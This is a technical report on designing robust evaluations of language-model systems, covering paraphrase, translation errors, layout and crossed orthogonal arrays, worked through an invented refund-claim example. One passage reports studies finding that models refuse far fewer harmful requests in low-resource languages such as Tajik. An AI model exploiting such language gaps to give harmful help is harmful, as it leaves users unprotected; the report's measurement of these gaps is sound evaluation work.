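An experimenter needs a list of candidate factors before deciding which to treat as control and which as noise. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) surveys the conditions that US military testers might vary when testing a system that answers questions from a collection of documents. It covers the users, their prompts, the tasks, the documents, the system and the answers, and suggests levels for many of the factors. Typos, for instance, can vary in number, in kind (a keyboard slip, a phonetic spelling, an autocorrect error) and in whether they fall on a key term. O'Brien recommends testing each question both with and without the typo.

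The survey groups factors by where they arise, not by whether they are control or noise. For a developer tuning such a system, the roles might be:

| Entry in the survey | Role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, jargon, the user's expertise | Noise | Users vary, but the right answer doesn't |
| Quality of scanned documents | Noise, or control | Depends on whether the organisation can rescan them |
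| Configuration of the system | Control | The developer sets it |
| False assumption in the prompt | Part of the item | The model should now correct the user |
| Topic missing from the documents | Part of the item | The right answer is now "I don't know" |
| Whether the answer is successful or consistent | Result | The experimenter measures it and cannot set it |

Treating a false assumption in the prompt as noise would be a serious mistake. A system that gave the same answer with and without the assumption would look perfectly robust, even though it had failed to correct the user.

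O'Brien advises testers to hold the system fixed during a test and to repeat the whole test for each new configuration. Each test then measures one system, and a series of them amounts to an experiment with configuration as the control factor. The configurations are not run in random order, which is a drawback.

The list is also far too long to test in full, as O'Brien warns. The survey suggests eight factors for prompts alone, which would make 256 combinations even with only two levels each.

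### Paraphrase has no natural list of levels

An experimenter can list the languages a product supports or the levels of reasoning effort it offers, but not all the ways to word a prompt. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, writes that people can express the same thought in "virtually infinite ways". One of Wahle's examples is "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do", which have the same meaning but no words in common.

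If an experimenter numbers five wordings and enters "paraphrase" as a factor with five levels, the effects of the individual levels are hard to interpret. Paraphrase 3 is just a sentence that someone happened to write, unlike a level such as English, which will mean the same thing in next year's experiment. If every item has its own paraphrases, paraphrase 3 of one question shares only its number with paraphrase 3 of another, so an average effect for "paraphrase 3" is meaningless.

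Replacing the numbers with features that recur, such as politeness or length, might help, but only if the features have consistent effects. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such effects in judge prompts, which instruct a language model to grade a piece of text. They had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each prompt and ran five models on all five wordings, with almost no randomness.

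The study measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Repeating an identical prompt gave 0.89. When the wording changed, a model's agreement with its own earlier grades averaged 0.40. (The paper's text also gives 0.24, which may pool the results differently.) Human graders given the same paraphrased instructions reached 0.80, so people mostly treated the wordings as the same task.

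The low randomness matters to this comparison, because at a temperature of 0.7, repeating an identical prompt gave only 0.39.

Subasic and colleagues then had GPT-5 code 50 judge prompts on six dimensions of wording:

- how the prompt describes the judge's role
- whether it gives a command or makes a statement
- how it lays out the criteria
- how strictly it specifies the output format
- how much context it gives
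- how formal its vocabulary is

For each of six dimensions, they tested whether some kinds of wording made different models agree more with each other. To see what chance alone would produce, they shuffled the codes 10,000 times among prompts for the same task. None of the dimensions consistently raised agreement, and five did no better than chance. The sixth was strictness about the output format. Overall, kappa rose by a significant 0.076 for each step on a four-step strictness scale, but adjusting for the other features reduced this to 0.031, which was not significant. In the one group of prompts written to span that scale, the rise was only 0.005 per step.

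This evidence is limited because, with only about five wordings per task, a feature would need a large effect to stand out. The researchers also coded the features afterwards instead of varying them by design, and they measured agreement between models, not accuracy. Wahle reports that rewriting instructions according to types of paraphrase improved title generation, text completion and summarisation by about 6% each, so some features of wording may well help on some tasks.

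An evaluator has no good reason to expect "formal" or "polite" wording to have one effect that carries over to new prompts. Treating wordings as a sample from the many that users might type, as a random-effects analysis does, is safer. An evaluator who wants to study politeness needs several polite and several blunt versions, because with only one of each, the difference in results could come from any word in either prompt.

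The judge prompt is a control factor, because the evaluator writes it. The study suggests that searching for the best wording gains little. On the three datasets with human ratings, the original prompt ranked third or fourth out of five, but its correlation with those ratings was at most 0.02 below the best. Averaging the grades from all five wordings helped more, raising the correlation from 0.42 to 0.54 on one dataset and by 0.05 and 0.08 on the others. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gain may come from grading five times rather than from varying the words.

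### What a language gap can mean

Languages can be listed as the levels of a factor, but a difference between two languages is harder to interpret than a difference between two reasoning-effort settings. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), one open model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English and 92% in Tajik. A gap between languages can come from bad translation, content specific to one culture, or a real difference in the model's behavior.

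Translation errors are common in multilingual tests. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines machine translations of English tests into other EU languages. One French version of a question about morality translated "wrong" as "faux", which means factually false. A Danish translation changed a question about stopping distance into one about stopping time.

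The researchers had GPT-5.2 mark the translation errors and compared eight models' answers to the translated questions with their answers to the English originals. For 63% of the answers, GPT-5.2 found at least one error in the translated question. Models were about 6.8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when the translation contained an error, after accounting for whether they had answered the English version correctly. Multiplying these two figures gives an overall loss of about 4.3 points. The estimate is rough, because GPT-5.2's marks agreed only moderately well with those of professional translators and the errors may cluster in questions that are hard to translate for other reasons. If the Swahili items in the invented example were as flawed, translation errors would account for about 4 of the 12 points between English and Swahili.

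Translation errors affect a robust design experiment less than they affect a measurement of the language gap. Thellmann and colleagues found that removing the estimated effect of the errors left the ranking of models almost unchanged, which suggests that the errors lower every model's score by a similar amount. If the effect is also similar for every system prompt, the errors add about the same amount to the language gap under prompts A and B, and the difference between the two gaps barely changes. That difference is the control-by-noise interaction the developer is looking for. Prompt B could be an exception, because it tells the model to restate the question, and the model might correct a mistranslation as it does so.

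Checking sentence by sentence misses some translation problems. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes tests whose questions and answers were translated separately, so that some no longer fitted together grammatically in languages such as Ukrainian. In a multiple-choice test, that mismatch could give the answer away.

Even a perfect translation keeps the culture of the original. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared translations of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge written in English, with tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages, and ranked 29 models on each. The ranking on Swedish university entrance and professional exams nearly matched the ranking on translated MMLU, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. For questions about Swedish people and events, tau was only 0.51. That test was also the only one without multiple-choice options, so the format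 could explain part of the difference. Local content also doesn't always change the ranking much. Tau was 0.82 for the Danish citizenship test, where about 95% of the questions depend on local or cultural knowledge.

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic, warns that translated tests may reward English-oriented reasoning over an understanding of the local culture. Checking a translation's grammar won't reveal this problem. In *Be My Cheese?* (2026), native speakers of 15 languages rated machine translations, and their ratings for idioms, puns and holidays diverged sharply from grammatical accuracy.

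There is also good evidence of real differences in behaviour. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages, and counted refusals of each separately in case the model was worse at following instructions in some languages. The model refused fewer harmful requests in languages with less training data, but its internal activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones well above chance in all 23. That distinction should have largely disappeared if translation had garbled the requests, so the model seems to have had the information to refuse but failed to act on it.

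Training may be part of the cause. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that safety training in English alone did not ensure safety in other languages, even for the same kinds of harm. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared English with five other languages and found that safety training usually reduced usefulness more in the other languages, often while protecting users less.

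Whether to treat language as noise depends on the purpose of the experiment. A company that must serve everybody with one system prompt should treat it as noise and look for a prompt that narrows the gap between languages. A safety researcher who wants to know whether Tajik speakers get the same protection as English speakers is measuring that gap, and should report each language separately because an average of 4.9% and 92% describes neither group. For a company deciding which languages to launch in, language is a control factor.

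Language can even be a signal, since most users expect a reply in the language they wrote in. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* therefore recommends measuring whether the model replies in the prompt's language as well as whether it refuses.

### The user's layout and the evaluator's answer format

Studies of formatting often combine two conditions that different people control. The user controls the layout of a message, including its line breaks, bullet points and stray spaces, so layout is noise. The evaluator or developer decides how the model must present its answer, for example as a single letter inside a tag. If other software has to read the answer, the developer can test several answer formats and pick one, so the answer format is a control factor. Otherwise the answer format should stay fixed.

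Romanou and colleagues kept the answer tag the same while they changed the layout of the questions, but answers outside the tag scored zero, so their score still mixes the two conditions. It would help to record both whether the program could read each answer and whether a person or a second model judged it correct.

The order and labels of multiple-choice options, which Sclar, Habba and their colleagues varied, are not clearly control factors or noise. The evaluator has to choose some order, and averaging over several makes the measurement fairer. But few users type out four labelled options, so the variation between orders is weak evidence of what users will experience.

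Layout is noise only when it doesn't affect the meaning. O'Brien has separate levels for formatting that "encodes meaning" and formatting that is "decorative". Bold type might mark a rule that overrides all the others, or it might just mark a heading. In code, a space in the middle of a variable's name stops a program from running. When Romanou and colleagues applied typos, split words and similar changes to a programming test, Qwen3 32B's score fell from 37% to 1% because the model copied the damage into its code, so these changes did not leave the task intact.

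### Checking that a variant preserves the task

Researchers disagree about how much a prompt can be reworded before the change no longer counts as noise. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats typos, line breaks and synonyms as noise, but a fully paraphrased judge prompt as a new measuring instrument. Kishore accepts paraphrases as noise unless they change what the prompt measures, for instance by adding a criterion. Kishore calls this "a substantive decision, not a technical one", and says two experts should confirm that the wordings are equivalent before anyone collects data. However, wordings that are almost identical make a model look more consistent than it is.

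It can be difficult to decide whether a change in wording is a control factor or noise. In one pair of prompts from Subasic and colleagues, the first asks whether a response is "understandable" and the second whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense legal paragraph might pass the first test and fail the second. Three people rated whether pairs of prompts in the study called for the same task, and their average rating was 76 out of 100, which is high but leaves room for differences like this one.

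Similarity scores from a language model are a poor substitute for such checks. In one of Wahle's examples, deleting one word, "not", from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the advice. In Subasic and colleagues' study, pairs of prompts with more similar embeddings did not produce more consistent grades, but nearly all the pairs were so similar that the comparison was unlikely to reveal a link.

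For questions with a known answer, Brittlebench uses a more practical criterion. A variant preserves the task if the right answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to reach it. Romanou and colleagues checked the four changes most likely to fail this test: typos, missing common words, merged words and split words. For each change on each of six benchmarks, three experts labelled 35 examples and GPT-5 labelled 100. GPT-5 labelled crucial information as preserved in all but five of its 2,400 examples (99.8%). Typical failures involved splitting "greater than" or deleting "of" from a statement about quantities.

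The 99.8% figure comes from GPT-5, and the experts may have been stricter. They and GPT-5 agreed on 94% of the cases they both judged. If that refers to the same yes-or-no decision, the experts must have found failures in around 5% of cases, since GPT-5 found almost none. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of four-option questions right and has to guess when a typo has ruined the question. Ruining 0.2% of the questions would lower its score by 0.1 points, but ruining 5% would lower it by almost 3. The word-level changes in Brittlebench lower most models' scores by 6 to 10 points, so a failure rate of 5% could explain a good part of the loss.

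The researchers checked GPT-4o's paraphrases separately by having three people rate them on a five-point scale. About 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. The researchers mixed in some deliberately bad paraphrases to make sure the raters were using the whole scale. None of these checks covered the programming test.

Variants that preserve the task may still differ in difficulty. This is a problem when an analysis pools them, because pooling usually assumes they are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, the experimenter has no reason to expect one variant to do better than another. O'Brien makes a similar point about right-or-wrong scoring, where the usual confidence intervals can mislead if the trials are not interchangeable.

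Brittlebench's statistical model treats each result as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the item, and a random effect of the variant, with the random effects averaging zero. This assumes that all the variants of an item are exchangeable. The results contradict that assumption, since putting quotation marks around a prompt hurts performance far more than adding spaces around punctuation. The brittleness score therefore mixes predictable differences between kinds of change with unpredictable differences between individual prompts.

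A better approach is to make the kind of change a factor with named levels, such as "typos" and "no typos", and to assume exchangeability only within a level. Typos that a program inserts at random are exchangeable by construction. If people wrote half of the paraphrases and a language model wrote the rest, the paraphrases are not exchangeable, so the experimenter should record whether a person or the model wrote each one and treat that as another factor.

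## How would a robust design experiment on a language model work?

Suppose a company uses a language model to decide whether customers' refund claims meet its policy. The company, its system and all the scores below are invented. It has 200 past claims for which it knows the right decision, and it can change three things about its system. These are the control factors:

- A, decision criteria: the system prompt either just asks for a decision (no) or also lists the policy's conditions one by one (yes).
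- B, reasoning effort: low or high.
- C, answer format: free text, or a structured answer with the decision in a fixed field.

The company cannot control how customers write, which gives it three noise factors:

- p, wording: the original claim or a reworded version.
- l, language: English or Swahili.
- f, layout: plain text, or text marked up with headings and bullet points.

Six factors at two levels make 64 possible cells. This experiment uses 16 of them, chosen with two small tables.

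### The inner and outer arrays

Engineers call the table of control factors the inner array and the table of noise factors the outer array. *Taguchi Designs* (2026), by the statistical software company JMP, describes the full design as "the cross product of the two arrays", which means the experiment tests every row of the inner array under every row of the outer array.

The company's inner array has four rows, each describing one version of the system:

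| System | A: criteria | B: effort | C: format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No (−1) | Low (−1) | Structured (+1) |
| 2 | No (−1) | High (+1) | Free (−1) |
| 3 | Yes (+1) | Low (−1) | Free (−1) |
| 4 | Yes (+1) | High (+1) | Structured (+1) |

The outer array also has four rows, each describing one way a claim might arrive:

| Condition | p: wording | l: language | f: layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original (−1) | English (−1) | Marked-up (+1) |
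| 2 | Reworded (+1) | English (−1) | Plain (−1) |
| 3 | Original (−1) | Swahili (+1) | Plain (−1) |
| 4 | Reworded (+1) | Swahili (+1) | Marked-up (+1) |

In such a table, the columns for A and B contain all four combinations of two levels, and multiplying their codes row by row gives the column for C. The column for f is likewise the product of p and l. This fits a third factor into four rows, but the effect of C can't be distinguished from an interaction between A and B.

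Both tables are orthogonal arrays of strength two. The review *Orthogonal Arrays* (Lin and Stufken, 2025) defines an array of strength t as one in which any t columns contain every combination of levels equally often. In the inner array, for example, each level of effort and each answer format appears once with criteria and once without. If only two of the three control factors turn out to matter, the four rows contain every combination of those two, whichever two they are.

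An orthogonal table requires combining levels freely, which prompt writers can't always do. *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) studies experiments in which every prompt must contain the same number of optional components, such as worked examples or an instruction to check the answer, because long prompts can make a model reason worse. The components then can't vary independently. If each prompt must contain exactly two of three components, a prompt with the first two can't have the third. Orthogonal arrays are usually impossible under this rule, so the paper constructs tables that are as close to balanced as the rule allows. The refund company doesn't have this problem because only one of its control factors adds text to the prompt.

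Crossing the two arrays gives 16 cells, and the model judges the same 200 claims in each cell, for a total of 3,200 answers. The company first prepares four versions of each claim, one for each row of the outer array, and then runs every version through all four systems. Preparing the 800 texts is probably the hardest part, because someone has to check that each rewording and translation still calls for the same decision. Adding rows to the inner array would require more answers from the model but no new texts.

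The company should also use the same grader for the free-form and structured answers. If a program scored only the structured ones, a difference in scores between the formats could come from the program.

The experimenter can repeat each cell by running the whole design again. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* points out that stacking copies of an orthogonal array produces another orthogonal array, so the repeated design stays balanced.

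### What a test in English would miss

A real company would see only its observed scores. In an invented example we can also know the truth, and here the true share of right decisions in a cell is

y = 0.80 + 0.04A + 0.02p − 0.06l + 0.05Al

Each letter is −1 or +1, as in the tables, so moving a factor from one level to the other changes the score by twice its coefficient. Listing the criteria raises the average score by 8 points, rewording raises it by 4, and Swahili lowers it by 12. The last term is a control-by-noise interaction between the criteria and the language. Reasoning effort, answer format and layout have no effect, but the company does not know that when it starts.

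Putting the codes into the formula gives the 16 true scores:

| System | Original, English, marked-up | Reworded, English, plain | Original, Swahili, plain | Reworded, Swahili, marked-up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no criteria) | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 2 (no criteria) | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 3 (criteria) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 4 (criteria) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

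A company that tested only in English would average the first two columns of scores, get 0.87 without criteria and 0.85 with them, and leave the criteria out. Over all four conditions, systems with criteria average 0.84 and those without average 0.76, because the criteria lower the average by 2 points in English but raise it by 18 in Swahili.

Some evidence suggests that a gap of this kind is realistic. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) describes models each trained to reason in one language. Researchers gave each model the same tests in English and in its own language. Every non-English model scored higher in English, even though its later training had included no English. The difference was about four times as large for Swahili as for the three European languages.

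The assumption that reasoning effort does not change the language gap is roughly consistent with *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a test of AI agents in many languages. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.7 at two levels of effort in English, Italian, Japanese and Turkish, and most of the gap between English and the other languages remained at both levels. In this report's notation, they measured the interaction between B and l. But both levels were near the top of the scale, so we can infer little from the result about moving from low effort to high.

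The example depends on an interaction between explicit criteria and language, which no study seems to have measured. *Space-Filling Designs for Robustness Experiments* (2017) notes that important control-by-noise interactions are usually unknown beforehand, which is why an experiment is needed to look for them.

### How much variation the noise causes

The averages do not show how unevenly a system treats its users. For that, the company can calculate the transmitted variance (the variance due to noise), starting by collecting the terms that contain each noise factor:

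y = (0.80 + 0.04A) + 0.02p + (−0.06 + 0.05A)l

Georgia Tech's *Robust Parameter Design* makes the calculation easy by assuming that each noise factor takes the values −1 and +1 equally often and independently of the others. Such a factor has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Multiplying it by a number multiplies its variance by the square of that number, and the variances of independent terms add up, so

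Var(y) = 0.02² + (−0.06 + 0.05A)²

Without criteria, A is −1 and the multiplier on language is −0.11. The variance is 0.0004 + 0.0121 = 0.0125, which gives a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. With criteria, A is +1 and the multiplier shrinks to −0.01. The variance is 0.0004 + 0.0001 = 0.0005, which gives a standard deviation of about 2 points.

Multiplying out the square gives Var(y) = 0.0065 − 0.006A. The company can see that changing A from −1 to +1 is worthwhile because it reduces the variance, and that none of its other settings affects the variance.

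No control factor, including A, interacts with p, so none of them reduces the 0.0004 of variance due to wording. Customers who write the original version get a score 4 points lower under every system.

These results rest on the assumption that half the customers write in Swahili. The experiment gave each language half the cells because that is the most efficient way to compare them, and the company's actual customers may be quite different. If a share q of them write in Swahili, the variance of l is 4q(1 − q) instead of 1, and the average score changes too:

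| Share writing in Swahili | Average without criteria | Average with criteria | Standard deviation without | Standard deviation with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.760 | 0.840 | 11.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 10% | 0.848 | 0.848 | 6.9 points | 2.1 points |
| 5% | 0.859 | 0.849 | 5.2 points | 2.0 points |

At 10% the two averages are equal, and the only reason to prefer the criteria is that they treat customers more evenly. Below 10%, the company must give up a little average accuracy to raise the accuracy for Swahili speakers from 65% to 83%. Most companies would probably think that a good trade, but the experiment can't settle that question of fairness and cost.

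Statisticians have studied this problem in factories. Bingham and Nair (2012), in *Noise Variable Settings in Robust Design Experiments*, write that experimenters rarely know how their noise factors vary in use and often choose the levels for convenience. They show that a convenient choice can make small effects on the spread look important and hide large ones. For crossed arrays, they propose analysing each noise factor separately. In the refund example, we would report that language contributes 0.0121 without criteria and 0.0001 with them, and that wording contributes 0.0004 in both cases. Anyone who later learns the true share of Swahili speakers can reweight the language part without repeating the experiment.

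Most of the theory assumes noise that varies continuously, like temperature. Brenneman and Myers, two industrial statisticians, studied categorical noise and found that an experimenter's assumptions about it affect both the choice of the robust setting and the estimate of the variance. Language and layout are categorical. If −1 and +1 stand for two temperatures, a factory can make a reasonable guess about the temperatures in between. Languages don't lie on a scale like this, so an example that tests English and Swahili supports no prediction about customers who write in Hausa.

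### Two ways to analyse the scores

The company could reach its decision by either of two standard analyses. Georgia Tech's slides call them location-dispersion modelling and response modelling.

Location-dispersion modelling reduces each row of the inner array to two numbers, the average of its scores and the logarithm of their variance. The analyst then looks for control factors that affect either number. With the true scores from the example, the results would be:

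| System | A | B | C | Average | Sample variance s² | ln s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0.76 | 0.0167 | −4.09 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.76 | 0.0167 | −4.09 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0.84 | 0.0007 | −7.31 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.84 | 0.0007 | −7.31 |

The sample variance divides by three instead of four, so it is a third larger than the transmitted variance. The fitted equations are 0.80 + 0.04A for the average and −5.70 − 1.61A for the log variance. A has both a location effect and a dispersion effect, while B and C have neither. Adding the criteria lowers the log variance by 3.22, which divides the variance by 25. Analysts use the logarithm because control factors tend to multiply the variance, and because a model of the variance itself could predict a negative number. Taguchi's signal-to-noise ratio would combine the two columns of results into one.

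Response modelling skips the row summaries and fits one equation to all 16 scores, with terms for the control factors, the noise factors and the interactions between them. Each coefficient is the average of the 16 scores after each score is given a plus or minus sign. For the interaction Al, the sign is plus if A and l have the same code and minus if they differ. Systems 1 and 2 each contribute 0.85 + 0.89 − 0.63 − 0.67 = 0.44, and systems 3 and 4 each contribute −0.83 − 0.87 + 0.81 + 0.85 = −0.04. The total is 0.80, which divided by 16 gives 0.05, the coefficient in the true formula.

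The 16 cells allow 15 such coefficients besides the overall average: three for the control factors, three for the noise factors and nine for the interactions between them. In the example, four of them are 0.04, 0.02, −0.06 and 0.05, and the other eleven are zero. In real data none would be exactly zero. Georgia Tech's slides plot the sizes of the coefficients in order against the sizes that chance alone would produce. Coefficients that reflect only chance fall close to a line, and real effects stand out from it. The company can also estimate the error from the number of answers. If all 3,200 answers were independent, each coefficient would have a standard error of about 0.007, so 0.05 would be unmistakable and 0.02 would be fairly clear.

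The analyst derives the transmitted variance from the fitted equation, as above. For language models, response modelling has two advantages over working with the log variance.

One is that it identifies the noise factor responsible. The log variance shows that systems 3 and 4 are steadier, but the company would have to go back to the individual scores to learn that language was the reason.

The other is that random error distorts the results less. A score near 84% on 200 independent claims has an error variance of about 0.0007, which is as large as the sample variance that wording and language cause in systems 3 and 4. The observed variance for those systems could therefore be double the true variance, and the 25-fold improvement could look like roughly 13-fold. Using the same claims in every cell reduces this problem, because a batch of hard claims then lowers all the scores together, but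 it doesn't remove the problem entirely.

In the leaf spring experiment, both analyses give the same answer on real data. The noise factor was the temperature of the oil that cooled the springs. The average heights in *Fractional Factorial Experiments at Two Levels*, another set of course slides, show that hotter oil lowered the springs' height by about 0.42 inches when they had been heated for 25 seconds, but by only about 0.09 inches after 23 seconds. In Georgia Tech's analysis of the log variance, heating time also matters, and the shorter time reduces the variance by a factor of about nine.

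The engineers made three springs under each combination of settings, including the oil temperature, so the same data also show how much springs varied when the settings were the same. That variance was between six and seven times as high at the higher furnace temperature as at the lower one, while heating time made much less difference. For a language model too, a setting that reduces variation across wordings may not reduce variation between repeated runs, so an evaluator who repeats each cell should calculate the two variances separately.

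The two analyses of the silicon experiment disagreed. In the analysis of log variance, oscillating rotation of the wafer holder gave about three and a half times the variance of continuous rotation. In the response model, the transmitted variance depends on the nozzle position and the deposition temperature, but not on rotation. The raw measurements suggest that this is because, under oscillating rotation, thickness varied a lot between the four faces of the holder, but no face was consistently thick or thin. Each was thickest in at least one run. The response model detects differences between faces only if they are consistent, whereas the log variance measures the spread whatever its pattern.

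Paraphrases could behave like those faces. If a different wording scored best under each system prompt, the scores could be scattered without any single interaction being large enough to notice. Calculating the log variance for each system is a useful check on the response model, although the log variance is sensitive to random error.

### What crossing the arrays guarantees

Using 16 cells instead of 64 makes some effects impossible to tell apart, or "aliased", but the crossed array protects the control-by-noise interactions that robust design needs. Statisticians call a main effect or two-factor interaction "clear" if it is not aliased with any other main effect or two-factor interaction. According to Georgia Tech's slides, when both arrays are standard two-level designs of this kind, every two-factor interaction between a control factor and a noise factor is clear in the crossed array.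 The slides use the same 16-cell design as the refund example, in which all nine control-by-noise interactions are clear and none of the six main effects is.

The language gaps show why this works. Subtracting each system's Swahili average from its English average gives 22, 22, 2 and 2 points. The subtraction cancels anything that raises all of a system's scores equally, such as a control factor's main effect or an interaction between two control factors. The company then compares the gaps across systems, which cancels anything that changes the gap by the same amount in every system, such as the main effect of language or an interaction between wording and layout. The difference between 22 and 2 can only come from interactions between control and noise factors.

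The apparent interaction between A and l could still involve other factors. In the inner array, the column for A is also the product of B and C, so the systems with criteria are the ones where effort and format have matching codes. The results would look the same if high effort with a structured answer and low effort with free text both narrowed the language gap. In the outer array, the column for l is the product of p and f, so A might instead be changing how wording and layout combine. A four-factor interaction, BCpf, would also look the same. The company has to assume that these higher-order interactions are small, which is the usual assumption in engineering and much weaker than assuming that no two control factors interact.

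The guarantee also doesn't cover the averages. The average score rose 8 points with criteria, but part of that rise could come from an interaction between effort and format, which the four rows of the inner array can't separate from the effect of the criteria. The company can therefore be more confident that the criteria narrow the language gap than that they raise the average score.

### Checking the chosen setting

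Reasoning effort and answer format made no difference to accuracy, so the company can choose them on other grounds. It chooses a system with criteria, low effort because it is cheaper, and structured answers because other software can read them more easily. The inner array does not include this combination, since system 3 uses criteria and low effort with free text. The fitted equation predicts an average of 0.84 for the new system, but nobody has run it.

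Robust design therefore ends with a confirmation run, a new test of the chosen setting. Stat-Ease's *Confirmation*, a help page for statistical software, describes the usual procedure. The experimenter runs the chosen setting several more times and checks whether the average result falls inside a prediction interval, which allows for error in both the original estimate and the new runs. More confirmation runs make the interval narrower.

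Suppose the company collects 200 new claims and tests each under all four noise conditions, which gives 800 answers. If these answers and the original ones were all independent, the 95% prediction interval would run from about 81% to 87%. But each claim appears in four versions, and a hard claim is often hard in all of them. If the model always got all four versions of a claim right or all four wrong, the interval would widen to about 77% to 91%. The correct width is somewhere between these two. Reusing the old claims would narrow the interval, but it would not show whether the result holds for new ones.

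The confirmation run should test the language gap as well as the average, because the company chose the criteria to narrow that gap. The equation predicts 85% in English and 83% in Swahili, a gap of 2 points. With this many answers, chance should rarely move the observed gap more than about 6 points from that prediction, so a gap near the original 22 points would be a clear failure.

*Chapter 12 Supplemental Text Material*, a supplement to a textbook on experimental design, describes a smaller engineering experiment on how to attach a connector to a nylon tube so that it is hard to pull off. The engineers tested each of nine combinations of four control factors under each of eight combinations of three noise factors. The noise factors were how long the parts were kept before the test, and at what temperature and humidity. A medium tightness of fit gave the strongest connection and made humidity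 almost irrelevant. After taking cost into account, the engineers chose a combination that was not among the nine and ran five more tests to confirm it.

All five used the low level of every noise factor, and the engineers reported good results. In the main experiment, the connectors had been weakest on average under those conditions, at 16.4 against 19.7 overall, so this was a reasonable check on the worst case. The engineers had chosen the new combination partly because they expected its strength to stay steady as the humidity changed, which this check could not test.

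A successful confirmation run doesn't show that the company has found the best setting. The textbook supplement warns that the confirmed result may be far from the optimum. A failed run is more informative. If the new system scored 70%, the most likely explanation would be that low effort and structured answers work badly together, which the original four rows could not rule out.

It also helps to run the old system on the new claims at the same time, in case they are easier or harder than the original 200. The company should test both systems under all four noise conditions. If it confirmed the result only in English to save money, it could expect about 85% from its new system and 87% from the one without criteria, and might go back to the one without criteria, which fails a third of its Swahili-speaking customers.

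## Do signal-to-noise ratios suit right-or-wrong answers and ratings?

In the refund example, the company kept two numbers for each version of its system, an average and a variance. Taguchi would have merged them into one score, the signal-to-noise ratio, and picked the settings that maximise it. Le and Shin, in *A literature review on RSM-based robust parameter design (RPD)*, count more than 60 such ratios, of which engineers widely use three:

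- Nominal is best, for results with a target, such as the thickness of a layer: 10 log₁₀(ȳ²/s²)
- Larger is better, for results such as strength or accuracy: −10 log₁₀[(1/n) Σ 1/yᵢ²]
- Smaller is better, for results such as error rates: −10 log₁₀[(1/n) Σ yᵢ²]

Here the yᵢ are the results under n noise conditions, ȳ is their average and s² is their sample variance. The ratios are in decibels, so an increase of 10 dB means a factor of ten and an increase of 3 dB means roughly a factor of two. A higher ratio is always better.

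For results with a target, Taguchi used the ratio in a two-step procedure. The engineer first sets the control factors to maximise the ratio, then brings the average to the target with an adjustment factor, which has a large effect on the average but not on the ratio. Critics wanted to minimise the variance in the first step instead, as Georgia Tech does for the silicon wafers. Joseph (2015) points out in *Taguchi’s Approach to Robust Parameter Design* that the adjustment factor must then not affect the variance.

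### Average and spread in one number

León, Shoemaker and Kacker, in *Performance Measures Independent of Adjustment* (1987), noticed a gap between Taguchi's aim and his practice. He said he wanted to minimise the average squared distance from the target, but what he maximised was a ratio. The two sometimes coincide. For results where smaller is better the target is zero, and the ratio is just the average squared result on a logarithmic scale. *Chapter 12 Supplemental Text Material* splits that average into two parts:

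(1/n) Σ yᵢ² = ȳ² + ((n − 1)/n) s²

A change in the ratio can therefore come from the average, the spread or both, and the ratio alone doesn't show which. In the refund example, the error rates without the decision criteria are 15, 11, 37 and 33%. The average of their squares is 0.0701, of which 0.0576 comes from the average error rate and 0.0125 from the spread. With the criteria, it is 0.0261, of which 0.0256 comes from the average and 0.0005 from the spread. Nearly three quarters of this reduction comes from the lower average, although the standard deviation fell to about a fifth of its earlier value.

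All three ratios rise when the company adds the criteria, but by very different amounts. The last two columns split each gain into the part that the change in the average would produce by itself and the rest, which is due to the change in spread.

| Ratio | Without criteria | With criteria | Gain | From the average | From the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger is better, on accuracy | −2.67 | −1.52 | 1.14 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
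| Smaller is better, on errors | 11.54 | 15.83 | 4.29 | 3.52 | 0.77 |
| Nominal is best, on accuracy | 15.40 | 30.25 | 14.85 | 0.87 | 13.98 |

The larger-is-better ratio is the natural choice for accuracy, but it barely reflects the change that the experiment was designed to detect. Maghsoodloo and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that explains why. When larger is better, the average matters more than the spread unless the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the reciprocals 1/y exceeds 17%. Here that coefficient is about 15% without the criteria and under 3% with them. The connector experiment from the textbook supplement had the same problem, since ranking its nine combinations of settings by the ratio instead of the plain average only swaps two neighbours.

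The nominal-is-best ratio does respond to the spread, but it is unsuitable because it can rank a consistently poor system above a much better one. A system that scores 30% in every condition, give or take half a point, would get 35.6 decibels, while the refund system that averages 84% gets 30.25.

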